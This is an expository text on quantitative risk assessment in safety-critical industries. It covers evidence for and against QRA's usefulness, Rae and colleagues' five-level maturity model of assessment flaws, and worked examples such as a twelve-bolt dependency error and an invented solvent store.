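Simulators and test questions can reveal overconfidence, but only on tasks with known answers. A crew's chance of missing a faulty gauge is measurable because crews miss it often. An expert whose estimates of valve failures are well calibrated may still have no idea how likely an unfamiliar chain of events is to defeat every safeguard, and more test questions about valves would not help.

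Thomas, whom Rae and Alexander cite, points out that standards for safety-critical systems require failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate, even at the least demanding level. Experts who approve such a figure never learn whether it was right. Rae and Alexander regard the approval as an endorsement, expressed as a probability, of the design and the work that went into it. The approval is therefore a process claim, and readers can judge it only if the experts explain which mechanisms they understand and which parts of the number are guesses.

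## Surveys and practitioner reports on whether assessment improves safety

QRA might improve safety even if its totals are wrong. The usefulness claim is that it does at least some good, and the cost-effective usefulness claim is that it improves safety more than similar work without numbers. Most of the evidence for either claim comes from practitioners describing their own experience.

### Apostolakis's defence

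In his reply to critics in the popular press, Apostolakis contrasts QRA with traditional safety analysis. Traditional analysts start from a possible failure and ask what would follow. If the consequences are unacceptable, they add a spare component or a wider safety margin, without knowing how much this lowers the probability of those consequences. QRA analysts start from the harm and work through thousands of combinations of failures that could lead to it.

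Apostolakis says that ranking the scenarios keeps engineers from spending money on insignificant ones, and that the model gives different disciplines a common picture of the system. He says stating the uncertainties shows what the experts don't know, and so where research is needed. He also says that analysts want to understand how a system can fail, and that experienced analysts grow more suspicious as the reported probabilities get lower.

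These benefits depend on accuracy to different degrees. A fault tree with no probabilities in it could still give engineers a shared understanding. A ranking is useful only if the relative frequencies are roughly right. The ASSURANCE teams agreed about the most frequent accident but much less about the others. Error ranges help to direct research only if they reflect the actual uncertainty, and in an earlier European exercise they were far too narrow.

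Apostolakis also describes how industries come to accept QRA. Engineers are sceptical at first, then begin to act on results that reveal previously unknown ways the system can fail. Much later, they relax some existing safety requirements because the results show that these achieve little. The American nuclear industry reached this last phase in 1998, after about a quarter of a century.

The last phase needs much more accurate numbers than the one before. When engineers add a safeguard because an assessment revealed an overlooked failure, overestimating the failure's probability mostly wastes money, but if they remove a safeguard because it hardly matters in the model, an error can kill people. Apostolakis replies that the traditional requirements remain largely intact and that the NRC uses QRA to complement its older policy of providing several layers of defence. This limits the harm from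 a wrong number, but it also makes it harder to tell how much of a plant's safety is due to QRA.

### The cases that practitioners cite

The best-known case is Three Mile Island. In the early 1970s, reactor designers concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe. The WASH-1400 study of 1975, which reviewers criticised on other grounds, found that smaller breaks and operator error contributed more to the risk. In March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape, much as a small pipe break would. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

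The analysts had identified the right kind of accident four years before it happened, which counts in favour of their method. The case shows that QRA can produce a good warning, but because the accident still happened, it does not show that the warning made the plant safer. Another warning, which involved no probabilities, followed an incident in September 1977, when the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and the operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors wrote a memo about the danger, but the company did not pass it on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

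The operators' mistake was an error of commission, an action that makes an accident worse. In 2003, 24 years later, Apostolakis still listed such errors among the things QRA does not handle well, along with software failures, safety culture, and errors in design and manufacturing.

Apostolakis himself first cites other lessons from the 1975 study. Nuclear safety experts had believed that severe core damage was extremely unlikely and would always be catastrophic. The study estimated that it would occur once in every 10,000 to 100,000 reactor-years, much more often than they had expected, and showed that it would not always be catastrophic. The study also identified an important route that traditional analysis had missed, by which radioactivity could bypass the containment building.

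The lesson about frequency is useful only if the estimate was closer to the truth than the belief it replaced. It probably was, since American reactors had one core damage accident in their first 3,839 reactor-years. An estimate can therefore correct a less accurate belief even if it is too inaccurate to compare with a safety target.

Apostolakis describes a space shuttle case that is closer to a comparison of methods. Engineers studying the auxiliary power units had used failure mode and effects analysis, which does not include probabilities, to identify 313 scenarios, and had put 106 of them on a list of critical items. A later QRA attributed 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle to 20 scenarios, two of which were not on the list. Managing 20 scenarios is easier than managing 106, and finding the two missing ones looks like a clear gain.

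However, the only evidence that those 20 scenarios matter most is the QRA itself. If a scenario outside the 20 accounted for 0.1% of the calculated probability, but the analysts had made its frequency 1,000 times too low, its true contribution would equal the whole of the original total. The QRA analysts could also build on the earlier work. A fair test would have given another team the same time to improve the list without using probabilities.

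The Tooele incinerator in Utah, built to destroy chemical weapons, is the best of Apostolakis's cases because the assessment led to changes in the plant. During construction, analysts found that the risk to workers came mainly from the chance that chemical agent vapour could build up in a furnace's feed airlock and catch fire. The engineers added a vent to the airlock, and the operators limited how long anything could stay in it. This is good evidence for the claim that assessments are useful, but it is little evidence about cost-effectiveness, because a careful study without numbers might also have found the vapour problem.

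Apart from Three Mile Island, these cases come from a supporter of QRA who chose them to illustrate its benefits. Estimating how much a typical assessment achieves would also require knowing about the assessments that found nothing new, and what they cost.

### What the literature surveys add

A systematic survey can avoid this kind of selection. In their 2017 review, Goerlandt and colleagues asked what purposes people claim QRA serves and what evidence exists that it is valid for them. Their other two questions were about theories of validity, and about the features and frameworks that help reviewers validate a particular assessment.

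Rae and colleagues had done their own search and found very little direct evidence for or against QRA. They searched for the names of QRA techniques together with words such as "validation" and "effectiveness", asked on mailing lists, and followed the citations in papers that recommended the techniques. They traced one author's claim that fault trees underestimate risk "often by many orders of magnitude" to a hypothetical remark in another work.

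Sadeghi and Goerlandt (2021), in *The State of the Practice in Validation of Model-Based Safety Analysis*, examined how researchers validate the models they publish. They studied a sample of 151 articles published in the journal *Safety Science* from 2010 to 2019, with yearly numbers ranging from 7 in 2011 to 30 in 2019. They also tested whether validation was more common for some kinds of work than others.

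| Validation compared with | p-value |
|---|---|
| Safety concept (safety, risk, reliability or resilience) | 0.50 |
| Type of model | 0.54 |
| Country of origin | 0.60 |
| Industry | 0.60 |
| Stage of the system's life | 0.60 |

A p-value of 0.60 means that differences at least as large as those observed would arise by chance 60% of the time if there were no real link. Sadeghi and Goerlandt found no sign that one industry or type of model does better than the rest. But the 151 articles were spread across many countries and industries, with only a few in each group, so the tests could easily have missed moderate differences.

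Sadeghi (2023) concludes in the thesis *Validation in Risk and Hazard Analysis in Safety-Critical Industries* that validation is not common among researchers and that practitioners find it difficult because they lack clear guidance. Sadeghi proposed 15 tests for checking one hazard analysis technique and interviewed experts in that technique, who appreciated the guidance. Their approval is encouraging, but practitioners offer the same sort of evidence for QRA, and Sadeghi recommends further testing.

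These surveys also use "validation" variously to mean building confidence in a model, finding more hazards, or bringing the results closer to measured data. A model could be validated in any of these senses without evidence that its users built a safer plant.

### The case against numbers

Some critics think that quantification makes safety worse. Keith Miller, a British safety engineer, stopped working with QRA models after using and developing them for ten years. In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018) reports that QRA had given him no new insights and had only "put a number on things that were already understood". Apostolakis, who has comparable experience, says the opposite. Both may be right about their own projects, since engineers probably learn more from QRA when they first apply it to a system than after decades of similar studies.

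Miller's most specific complaint is that analysts use records of small leaks to estimate the frequency of large ones. Most recorded leaks are small and come from worn seals and loose fittings, while major accidents tend to start with design mistakes, maintenance errors or the failure of a whole pipe. Analysts also add up the risk from each piece of equipment, so every flange (a bolted joint between pipes) raises the calculated risk. Miller says that companies have built installations with welded joints to lower this figure, although flanges make it easier to isolate, inspect and maintain safety equipment. This is a plausible way for QRA to cause harm, but Miller gives no accident figures for the two kinds of installation, so the net effect is unknown.

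Miller (2022), in *How I Became a Better Safety Engineer*, describes an explosion that destroyed a water treatment building at a plant where he was responsible for safety engineering. Nobody died. A separator had failed, letting flammable liquid into the water system, and a heater ignited the vapour. The building was outside the area marked as risky in the QRA, and Miller calls the models a root cause because they had focused attention on the parts of the plant with the most equipment. The QRA missed the hazard, but so did the plant's other safety checks. The case has the same weakness as the success stories, because nobody knows whether engineers without a QRA would have looked in that building.

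Miller also rejects the common defence that errors cancel out when analysts compare two options. If the risks are 5 ± 1 and 4 ± 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 3, so the analysts can't be sure which option is safer. If both estimates are ten times too high for the same reason, the difference is ten times too high as well. The first point is sound. The second matters when someone weighs the difference against the cost of a safety measure, but a shared error of this kind does not change which option appears safer.

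Miller recommends replacing QRA with a "well-reasoned argument" that describes the hazards, the foreseeable accidents and the safeguards, and explains why further measures are not worthwhile. British law requires companies to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, but Miller says it does not require them to calculate the risks. He reports that his arguments succeeded in every safety case and saved money. But regulatory approval and lower costs don't show that the plants became safer, so his alternative's effect on safety is as untested as QRA's.

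Hopkins raises an objection in *Quantitative risk assessment* that would apply even if the numbers were perfectly accurate. Calling a risk acceptable implies that reducing it further is not worth the money, which implicitly puts a value on human life. People can reasonably ask to whom the risk is acceptable. Courts face the same dilemma, but they judge each case on its merits and never treat the question as finally settled. Hopkins thinks that QRA seems to settle it with an objective limit. This is a good argument against treating a numerical limit as final, but it is not a reason to avoid estimating the risk, because a court deciding whether a precaution costs too much still needs some idea of how much danger it would remove.

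*Quantitative Risk Assessments Are Useful but Have Limitations*, a paper from the oil industry, argues that QRA as companies now use it creates a mismatch between managing risks on paper and managing them in practice.

DNV's *Why quantify risks?* (2016) replies to several of these criticisms. DNV is a consultancy with a commercial interest in risk assessment, but it accepts that the estimates are often highly uncertain, especially for rare accidents, and that precision does not justify the method. It argues mainly that analysts have to be rigorous to produce the numbers at all, because they must consider the causes and consequences of each event and give each one a weight that others can challenge. It quotes the British safety regulator's view that even the attempt to quantify "imposes a discipline beneficial for safety".

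The article also points out that people are good at judging single scenarios but bad at adding them up. On an offshore platform, somebody has to combine the risks from fire, explosion, structural failure and helicopter flights. Miller's well-reasoned argument offers no obvious way to do this. The argument about discipline is weaker, because analysts might get the same benefit by drawing a careful fault tree without probabilities.

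### The comparison that would settle the question

An experiment could separate the effect of calculating probabilities from the effect of analysing a design systematically. Teams of similar skill would receive the same design, budget and deadline. One group would carry out a full QRA, and another would draw the same kinds of diagrams without probabilities. A third could write arguments of the kind Miller recommends. Teams would be assigned to methods at random so that the best analysts didn't all end up using the same one.

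The hardest part of testing whether QRA improves safety is measuring its effect on accidents, because major accidents are rare. Suppose that plants assessed qualitatively have one major accident per 10,000 plant-years and that QRA halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need roughly 500,000 plant-years of data in each group, or 500 years with 1,000 plants in each. They would expect about 50 accidents in the first group and 25 in the second.

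A quicker test could give teams a design with known defects and count how many each team found relative to what it spent. Rae and colleagues cite a proposal by Alexander and Kelly to count the distinct causal chains an analysis reveals. But a simple count would give trivial and deadly defects equal weight, and weighting them by importance would require a trusted measure of risk. If QRA provided such a measure, the experiment would be much less necessary.

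Using known defects would partly solve this problem, because a study's organisers could choose defects that had caused real accidents. The benchmark exercises show that several teams can assess one installation. One team in ASSURANCE did not calculate frequencies, but a single team is too few to separate the effect of the method from that of the people using it. The ASSURANCE organisers also did not measure whether any team's advice would have made the plant safer.

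Britain's offshore industry provides a rougher comparison. According to Miller, regulations from 1992 required QRA for oil and gas platforms, and a revision in 2005 removed the requirement. Researchers could compare leaks and injuries before and after the revision. But official guidance continued to encourage quantification, so many companies may have kept using QRA, and other changes in the industry would also have affected the results.

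There is also little incentive to run the experiment. Miller notes that different organisations collect the data, build the models and use the results, often without formal contact, and that some have a commercial interest in QRA. Rae and colleagues argue that those who claim QRA is useful should provide a way to measure its usefulness. DNV's article responds that QRA doesn't have to be proven superior, because it can work alongside other methods. This is enough to defend the claim that QRA is useful, but a company with a fixed safety budget still has to decide how much to spend on QRA.

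## The maturity model: five levels defined by the flaws an assessment still has

A regulator who receives a QRA has to decide whether to trust it, whatever the evidence about QRA in general. If the analysts say they avoided the usual mistakes, the regulator needs a list of those mistakes to check the claim. By 2014 several short lists existed, such as Hansson's seven myths of risk and the seven "deadly sins" that Ferkl and Dix presented at a conference on tunnel ventilation, but Rae and colleagues knew of no list that claimed to be comprehensive. They compiled their own and sorted the flaws into levels by how badly each can undermine an assessment.

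### Four criticisms applied to eight processes

They began with four kinds of criticism that other people had made of QRA in practice:

- Analysts build a poor model of how accidents happen.
- They choose poor inputs for it.
- They communicate or apply the results badly, especially the uncertainties.
- They let the results go out of date while people still rely on them.

Rae and colleagues then applied these criticisms to each of the eight processes of an assessment. For example, the last criticism suggests that the planning of actions is flawed if it includes no arrangement to check that the safeguards still work, and that the description of the system is flawed if it doesn't record which version of the design the analysts studied.

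They broke the broad concerns down into specific flaws over several rounds, using standards, academic papers on errors in risk assessment, published peer reviews and their own experience as reviewers. They added any error they found that the list did not cover, and ended up with 78 flaws in 19 categories. They assigned the levels by their own judgement and call the model a hypothesis, although they checked it against nine published peer reviews.

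### The grading rule

An assessment's level is the lowest level at which it still has a flaw. If *F* is the set of flaws in the assessment and ℓ(*f*) is the level of flaw *f*, then

$$\text{level} = \min_{f \in F} \ell(f)$$

An assessment with no flaws would be at the top level, called Omega. An assessment with twenty Level Three flaws and one Level Two flaw is at Level Two, and correcting only the Level Three flaws would not raise it.

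Applied strictly, the rule can put a thousand-page reactor study on the same level as a single page with no method, because leaving the version number off a design drawing is a Level One flaw. That grade is misleading for the study as a whole, and nuclear reviewers avoid the problem by grading parts of an assessment separately. The rule still makes sense as advice on what to fix first, because adding a version number takes minutes and a reader can't safely do without it.

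The rule also means that finding another flaw can lower an assessment's level but never raise it. A reviewer's grade is therefore an upper limit, and careless reviewers will tend to grade too high. The rule does save reviewers some work, because once they have found problems at one level, they have no immediate need to look for flaws at the levels above.

The treatment of failure data shows how the levels differ. At Level One, the analysts don't say where their failure rates came from. At Level Two, they do, and a reviewer can see that they guessed a rate although records were available. At Level Three, they used industry records but made too little use of the plant's own. At Level Four, they used both, and competent experts disagree about how much weight to give each. The boundaries leave room for judgement, so two reviewers could easily grade the same study differently. For example, ignoring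 available data is a Level Two flaw, but making too little use of it is a Level Three flaw.

### How much of the uncertainty comes from the flaws

Even a perfect analyst would be uncertain about a rare accident, because data and scientific knowledge are limited. Rae and colleagues define the middle levels by comparing this underlying uncertainty with the uncertainty that the flaws add. At Level Two, the flaws add far more, so that "the noise is greater than the signal". At Level Three, the two are probably comparable. At Level Four, most of the remaining uncertainty is underlying. At Level One, the record is too incomplete for anyone to make the comparison.

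They give no formula, but invented numbers make the idea concrete. Suppose limited knowledge leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction, and flaws add an independent error by a factor of *k*. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle, so the total factor is

$$10^{\sqrt{1^2 + (\log_{10} k)^2}}$$

| Level | Error from flaws (*k*) | Combined error | Combined error if research cuts the underlying factor from 10 to 2 |
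|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,000 | about 1,500 | about 1,000 |
| Three | 10 | about 26 | about 11 |
| Four | 2 | about 11 | about 2.7 |

The main reason for fixing low-level flaws first is that better research barely helps while they remain. A Level Two estimate is still out by a factor of about 1,000 after the research, whereas the same research makes a Level Four estimate four times as precise.

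A high level does not guarantee a small error, because the level measures how well the analysts did the work given what anyone could have known. The ASSURANCE teams, for example, disagreed widely about how much spilled ammonia evaporates from water because the science was incomplete. An assessment that handled this gap perfectly could reach Level Four and still be very uncertain.

### The nineteen categories

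In the table, the first digit of each category is its level.

| Category | Number of specific flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Source material not described | 3 | The analysts cite documents that the reader can't obtain |
| 1.2 Scope and objectives not described | 4 | No description of the system's boundary |
| 1.3 Methods not reported | 2 | An incomplete account of the method |
| 1.4 Results not reported | 3 | Ambiguous recommendations |
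| 2.1 Major problems with source data | 3 | A guess in place of available data |
| 2.2 Major omissions that the stated scope does not exclude | 7 | No software failures, or no maintenance work |
| 2.3 Mismatch with reality | 5 | The analysts assume that the system is safe if it behaves as designed |
| 2.4 Major inaccuracies | 3 | A model used outside the conditions for which it is valid |
| 2.5 Internal inconsistency | 3 | An OR gate where the fault tree needs an AND gate |
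| 2.6 Incorrect evaluation | 4 | No alternatives considered, such as further safeguards |
| 2.7 Misleading conclusions | 2 | A verbal summary that does not match the numbers |
| 2.8 Limitations not reported | 3 | No mention of uncertainty |
| 2.9 Systematic problems with how people did the work | 6 | A result that exactly meets the required target |
| 3.1 Too little rigour in selecting data | 7 | Old records used without asking whether they still apply |
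| 3.2 Incorrect processing of data | 6 | Connected failures treated as independent |
| 3.3 Uncertainty poorly described | 4 | No allowance for the chance that the model is wrong |
| 3.4 Shortfalls in conclusions and recommendations | 5 | No plan for keeping the assessment up to date |
| 4.1 Disputed data sources | 4 | Experts disagree about extrapolating from the data |
| 4.2 Insufficient scientific knowledge | 4 | A suspected cause of harm that no study confirms or rules out |

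Almost half of the specific flaws are at Level Two. Level One has 12, Level Two 36, Level Three 22 and Level Four 8.

### Level One: unrepeatable

At Level One, nobody can reconstruct the assessment in enough detail to tell whether the analysts did it properly. Rae and colleagues once found errors in a QRA, then learned that the designers had "already fixed" them. The analysts and designers had been working from different versions, which left Rae and colleagues with little confidence in the rest of the analysis.

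Other analysts hide their calculations in spreadsheet macros or computer code that no outsider can follow. Some leave the conclusions out of the report and present them separately on slides. Charles Haddon-Cave criticised this practice in his official review of the 2006 loss of Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan.

An unstated purpose is a Level One flaw partly because what clients want can influence analysts. Their final estimate may move towards the acceptable side of a target, and a reader who doesn't know the target can't watch for this.

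### Level Two: invalid

At Level Two, the assessment is documented well enough for a reviewer to see that it has serious flaws. Some of these flaws also concern the writing, such as a conclusion that contradicts the main text, but a reviewer can often resolve them from the report alone. Fixing a Level Two flaw will probably reveal other serious ones.

In Rae and colleagues' experience, analysts often leave out whole classes of causes, such as software, human error or maintenance. They may correctly estimate the likelihood of an accident from the causes they include, but then present it as the likelihood from all causes. Jack Crawford, a colonel and weapon safety assessor, describes an example in *What's Wrong with the Numbers?* (2001). The designers of a weapon chose an electromechanical device with an excellent record elsewhere, and calculated that it would fail about nine times in a billion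 operating hours. In a test of four devices, two failed within one hour of combined running time. At the calculated rate, the chance of two failures in an hour would be about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. The devices failed in two different ways that the analysts had not considered.

An omission counts as a Level Two flaw only if the stated scope does not exclude it. This exception is reasonable because other methods can cover a gap that readers know about, but analysts could misuse it by excluding everything difficult in one sentence. The model partly guards against this by also placing an assessment at Level Two if the analysts have narrowed the scope so far that they answer the wrong question.

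A similar view of omissions appears in *From Our Readers*, a written reply to Crawford by Vesely, Fragola and Stamatelatos (2002), who worked for NASA and one of its contractors. They grant that most assessments cover only failures to run, as when a fan stops, and ignore cases where everything runs but does not do the job, as when an air conditioner runs without cooling the room. They think the fault is not telling the reader about this limit, since the method can cover both kinds of failure.

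Ariane 5, a European rocket, shows how serious the second kind can be. Before its first flight in 1996, its estimated probability of success was 98.5%. The rocket exploded 40 seconds after launch, yet the inquiry reported no component that had behaved differently from its design. One failure can't refute an estimate of 98.5%, but the inquiry found that the design made this failure certain, and the analysts had not considered the real causes. This is why assuming that designed behaviour is safe is a Level Two flaw.

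Long reports by many authors also contradict themselves. In one that Rae and colleagues reviewed, the analysts judged a hazard acceptable because of a safeguard and referred readers to another section for the details. According to that section, the engineers had abandoned the safeguard because of technical problems. In another report, the analysts concluded that the available safeguards made every risk tolerable, but they had discussed safeguards for only some of the hazards.

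Even a carefully qualified risk estimate can mislead. An analyst might write that the risk is 1 × 10⁻⁸ per year if the failure rates hold and the model is correct. Managers may remember only the number, so it matters whether the analyst explains how much it depends on those two conditions. Calling the assumptions "conservative" does not solve the problem. Notarianni and Fischbeck, who studied fire safety models, found that assumptions described this way were often not cautious.

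### Level Three: valid but inaccurate

At Level Three, the flaws may distort the answer but probably don't dominate it, and the analysts can probably fix each one without uncovering further major errors. Many come from taking too little care with data. For example, analysts can choose wrongly between industry-wide records, which cover more equipment, and the plant's own records, which describe the right equipment. Other flaws are purely technical. Ferkl and Dix warn that spreadsheets designed for finance can be inaccurate with very small numbers.

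Some Level Three flaws matter only later, because a QRA describes the risk at one moment. The builders may depart from the design, and safeguards may become less effective over time. An assessment therefore stays at Level Three, even if its arithmetic is sound, when the analysts don't recommend how to monitor their assumptions and keep the study current.

### Twelve bolts

According to Rae and colleagues, the most common flaw they see in probability calculations is the wrong treatment of dependencies. Their most extreme example is an assessment of a mechanical containment system, in which the analysts put the probability of failure at 10⁻⁷² each time the system was needed. They had assumed that its twelve restraining bolts would fail independently. If each bolt has a one in a million chance of failing, the calculation is

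$$(10^{-6})^{12} = 10^{-72}$$

If somebody had tested the system every second since the Big Bang, the expected number of failures would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁵.

Now suppose that 1% of bolt failures have a cause that breaks all twelve, such as a bad batch of steel or a fitter who overtightens every bolt. The probability of losing all of them is then about

$$0.01 \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-8}$$

which is 10⁶⁴ times higher. The exact percentage hardly matters. If only one bolt failure in a million had a shared cause, the answer would be 10⁻¹², still 10⁶⁰ times the original figure. The analysts could safely ignore shared causes only if they accounted for fewer than one bolt failure in 10⁶⁶.

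Data on other equipment suggest that 1% is plausible. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from American nuclear plants to estimate that, for motor-driven pumps that fail to start, 1.07% of failure events disable two pumps together. The share is 1.94% when the cause is human, such as poor maintenance, and 3.47% when it is environmental, such as debris or abnormal temperature. A cause that stops two pumps might not break twelve bolts, but bolts have a dependency that standby pumps lack, because when one breaks, the others have to carry its load.

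Crawford dismisses such percentages as "arbitrary" and no substitute for understanding how failures are connected. Vesely and colleagues reply that analysts estimate them from actual failures, using databases that the NRC built for the purpose. That is true for pumps, but nobody has such records for a new containment system, so any percentage is a guess. Leaving shared causes out is a far worse guess, since it assumes they never occur. Even for nuclear equipment, the percentages are getting harder to estimate because common-cause events have become rarer, though that is good for safety. Ma and colleagues report 164 such events of all kinds from 1997 to 2001 but only 13 from 2017 to 2020.

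Before Rae and colleagues published the bolt example, the most extreme figure they had found in print was Crawford's. Analysts had told Crawford that the chance of a mine's fuze going off prematurely was 1 in 10⁴⁴. Crawford checked several assessments with a pocket calculator and found nothing wrong with the mathematics. This is typical of false independence, where analysts multiply correctly but wrongly treat the events as independent.

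Shared causes also matter in real accidents. Beer confirmed them in 11% of aircraft reports, but counted only definite cases, so the true share may be higher. The 11% figure is unsurprisingly higher than the 1% for pumps. If an aircraft has a backup for each important part, a single failure rarely causes an accident, so shared failures are overrepresented in the accidents that do happen.

The bolt example also shows a weakness in the model, which assigns each kind of flaw to a level in advance even though the damage a flaw does depends on the particular system. False independence is a Level Three flaw, and such flaws are supposed to distort a result without dominating it, but here it caused an error of 64 orders of magnitude. The bolt assessment would still be graded at Level Two, because an obviously unrealistic result is a flaw at that level. But that criterion only catches the mistake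 when the result looks absurd. With two bolts instead of twelve, the same mistake would have given 10⁻¹², about 10,000 times too low, and many reviewers would have seen nothing strange in it.

### Grading an invented assessment

A company stores drums of flammable solvent in a building with sprinklers. Either of two pumps can supply the water. The company has set its own limit for a major fire at once in a million years, or 10⁻⁶ per year. It hires consultants, who revise their report three times.

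| Version | What the consultants changed | Main flaws that remain | Level | Major fires per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | | No boundary (1.2), method (1.3) or data sources (1.1) | One | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Second | Documented everything | No deliveries or outside fires (2.2), no uncertainty (2.8), no operators consulted (2.9) | Two | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Third | Added the missing events and an error range | Pumps treated as independent (3.2), no allowance for errors in the model (3.3), no monitoring (3.4) | Three | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
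| Fourth | Corrected those flaws | Experts disagree about ignition (4.2) | Four | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The first version is a single page on which the consultants give the frequency and call it acceptable. In the second, they explain that the study covers all handling of the solvent on the site. They assume a serious spill once in 50 years, a 1 in 100 chance that it ignites, and a 1 in 100 chance that each pump fails:

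$$0.02 \times 0.01 \times (0.01 \times 0.01) = 2 \times 10^{-8}$$

The assessment has moved up a level, even though its number has not changed, because a reviewer can now see what is wrong with it. The spill rate covers only drums in storage, although the stated scope includes deliveries. Nobody asked the forklift drivers, who could have said that a serious spill happens about once in five years during unloading.

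For the third version, the consultants add these spills. They also add fires that start outside, for example through lightning, and reach the drums about once in 1,000 years:

$$(0.22 \times 0.01 + 0.001) \times 0.0001 = 3.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

The result is 16 times higher but still below the limit. The remaining problem is the estimated chance of losing both pumps. Maintenance records show that one pump failure in ten disables both, so the chance is about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001. In the fourth version, the consultants use this figure and calculate 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ fires per year, more than three times the limit, so the store fails after passing in all three earlier versions.

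At Level Four, one fire expert objects that the published ignition experiments took place at lower temperatures than the store reaches in summer. The expert thinks 3 spills in 100 would ignite, which would make the frequency 8.4 × 10⁻⁶. Nobody has data to settle the question, but the store fails either way, so the company can act without resolving it.

It replaces one of the pumps with a diesel model from another manufacturer, and everyone accepts that only 1% of pump failures will now disable both. The frequency falls to 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ with the consultants' ignition figure and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with the expert's. The assessment is still at Level Four, but whether the store passes now depends on which ignition figure is used.

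The order of the repairs affects the grade. If the consultants had corrected the pump calculation first and left the report at one page, their figure would have risen to 2.2 × 10⁻⁷, closer to the final answer. But the assessment would have stayed at Level One because no reader could have known why the new figure was better.

### What users can do at each level

Rae and colleagues hold that nobody can safely use a Level One assessment unless they know the missing facts from another source. Readers of the one-page report on the solvent store couldn't even use it to decide where to put the drums, since they don't know whether the figure covers the whole building.

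At Level Two, a skilled user with a specific decision to make may be able to work around the flaws. For example, an engineer who sees that the consultants left out deliveries could still use their work on spills in storage to judge whether stronger shelving is worthwhile, but could not use the total.

At Level Three, users can often work out the most that the flaws could change the result. In the third version of the store's assessment, the worst possible dependency is that every pump failure disables both pumps. The chance of losing the sprinklers would then be 0.01, and the frequency of a major fire 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Even without the maintenance records, a reader can tell that the corrected frequency would lie between 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. The limit for passing is inside that range, so a careful reader would not have accepted the claim that the store passed.

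At Level Four, users can treat the total as roughly accurate, within the documented limits. They could rely on it completely only at Level Omega. An assessment at that level would withstand every criticism, including any based on future science, so nobody can ever produce one. Peer review can bring a Level Four assessment closer to Level Omega, but some uncertainties will always cost too much to remove.

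The permission at Level Four is compatible with Rae and colleagues' conclusion that the accuracy claim is false, because that conclusion concerns QRA as people generally practise it, and an unusually good assessment could do better. But they do not compare the totals of Level Four assessments with actual accidents. In system safety, they could not find reports clear enough for reviewers to debate individual choices of data, so they took their examples from food and pesticide assessments.

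The level an assessment needs also depends on how widely people will use it. The engineer choosing shelves can ask the consultants what they left out. Someone who reads the figure in a public policy document can't, and may use it for a purpose the consultants never considered. Rae and colleagues therefore expect the range of valid users and uses to grow with each level.

### The borrowing from software engineering

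Software engineers had used maturity levels since the late 1980s. Their best-known scheme, the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), was developed at Carnegie Mellon University. *Maturity Models* describes it as a five-level ordinal scale for the maturity of an organisation. At the lowest level, "initial", work is ad hoc and sometimes chaotic, and success depends on individual effort. At the next, "repeatable", the organisation has basic project management. Weber and co-authors stress in their overview of the CMM that organisations need such a framework to decide which improvements to make first. SPICE is a later international scheme for assessing software processes.

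Rae and colleagues took two features from these schemes. A higher level means better work, and nobody can reach a level while the problems of a lower one remain. The scale is ordinal, so its numbers give only the order of the levels. A Level Four assessment is not twice as good as a Level Two assessment, and a company can't usefully average the levels of its reports.

They did not try to match the levels themselves, because the two models have different purposes. The CMM grades organisations, mostly by the practices they have adopted, whereas the QRA model grades a single assessment by the flaws it still has. The same word can also mean different things in the two models. A "repeatable" software organisation can repeat its earlier successes on similar projects, but a QRA is repeatable if outsiders can follow what the analysts did.

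Rae and colleagues still see a use for their model at the organisational level. They think a company that has produced one or two Level One assessments will typically produce more, so correcting the cause should be cheaper than repairing each report. This is plausible for flaws in documentation, since colleagues tend to share templates and habits. It is less obvious for a mistake like the one with the bolts, which may come from one analyst's misunderstanding.

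Rae and colleagues also want researchers to use the levels to choose what to study, starting with the lowest-level flaws that have no obvious remedy. Everyone already agrees that analysts should document their methods, so an experiment on that would waste money. One open question is whether a narrowly defined scope helps analysts concentrate or causes them to miss hazards just outside it. Rae and colleagues suggest checking the hazard logs of past projects, which could show when engineers identified each hazard and how much the risk estimates changed afterwards.

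## What published reviews found, and what they show about the maturity model

Rae and colleagues set three requirements for their maturity model. The list of flaws should be complete, covering every type of error analysts make, and realistic, leaving out errors that nobody makes. The order should also be appropriate, with Level One flaws worse than Level Two flaws and so on. To test the model, they checked nine published peer reviews of real assessments and recorded which of the 78 flaws the reviewers had reported.

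Eight of the nine assessments were American. A National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed the risks of a planned biodefence laboratory in Kansas, and the firm Radioactive Waste Management Associates reviewed a study of a landfill at Sandia National Laboratories. Outside experts reviewed two assessments for the Food and Drug Administration, and a scientific board reviewed two for the Environmental Protection Agency. Two more reviews covered the WASH-1400 reactor study and the space shuttle. The only European review covered a pesticide. Rae and colleagues name the weedkiller glufosinate but cite a review of an insect virus used as a pesticide, a kind of error that their model places at Level One. Readers can't tell which pesticide they meant.

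The table counts the flaws they recorded for each assessment.

| Assessment | Level One | Level Two | Level Three | Level Four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodefence laboratory | 2 | 21 | 12 | 4 | 39 |
| Landfill | 2 | 22 | 12 | 0 | 36 |
| Melamine in food | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| Gluten in food | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| WASH-1400 | 3 | 15 | 9 | 0 | 27 |
| Radon in drinking water | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |
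| Changes to the stratosphere | 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 17 |
| Pesticide | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Space shuttle | 4 | 11 | 5 | 0 | 20 |

### The Lewis review of WASH-1400

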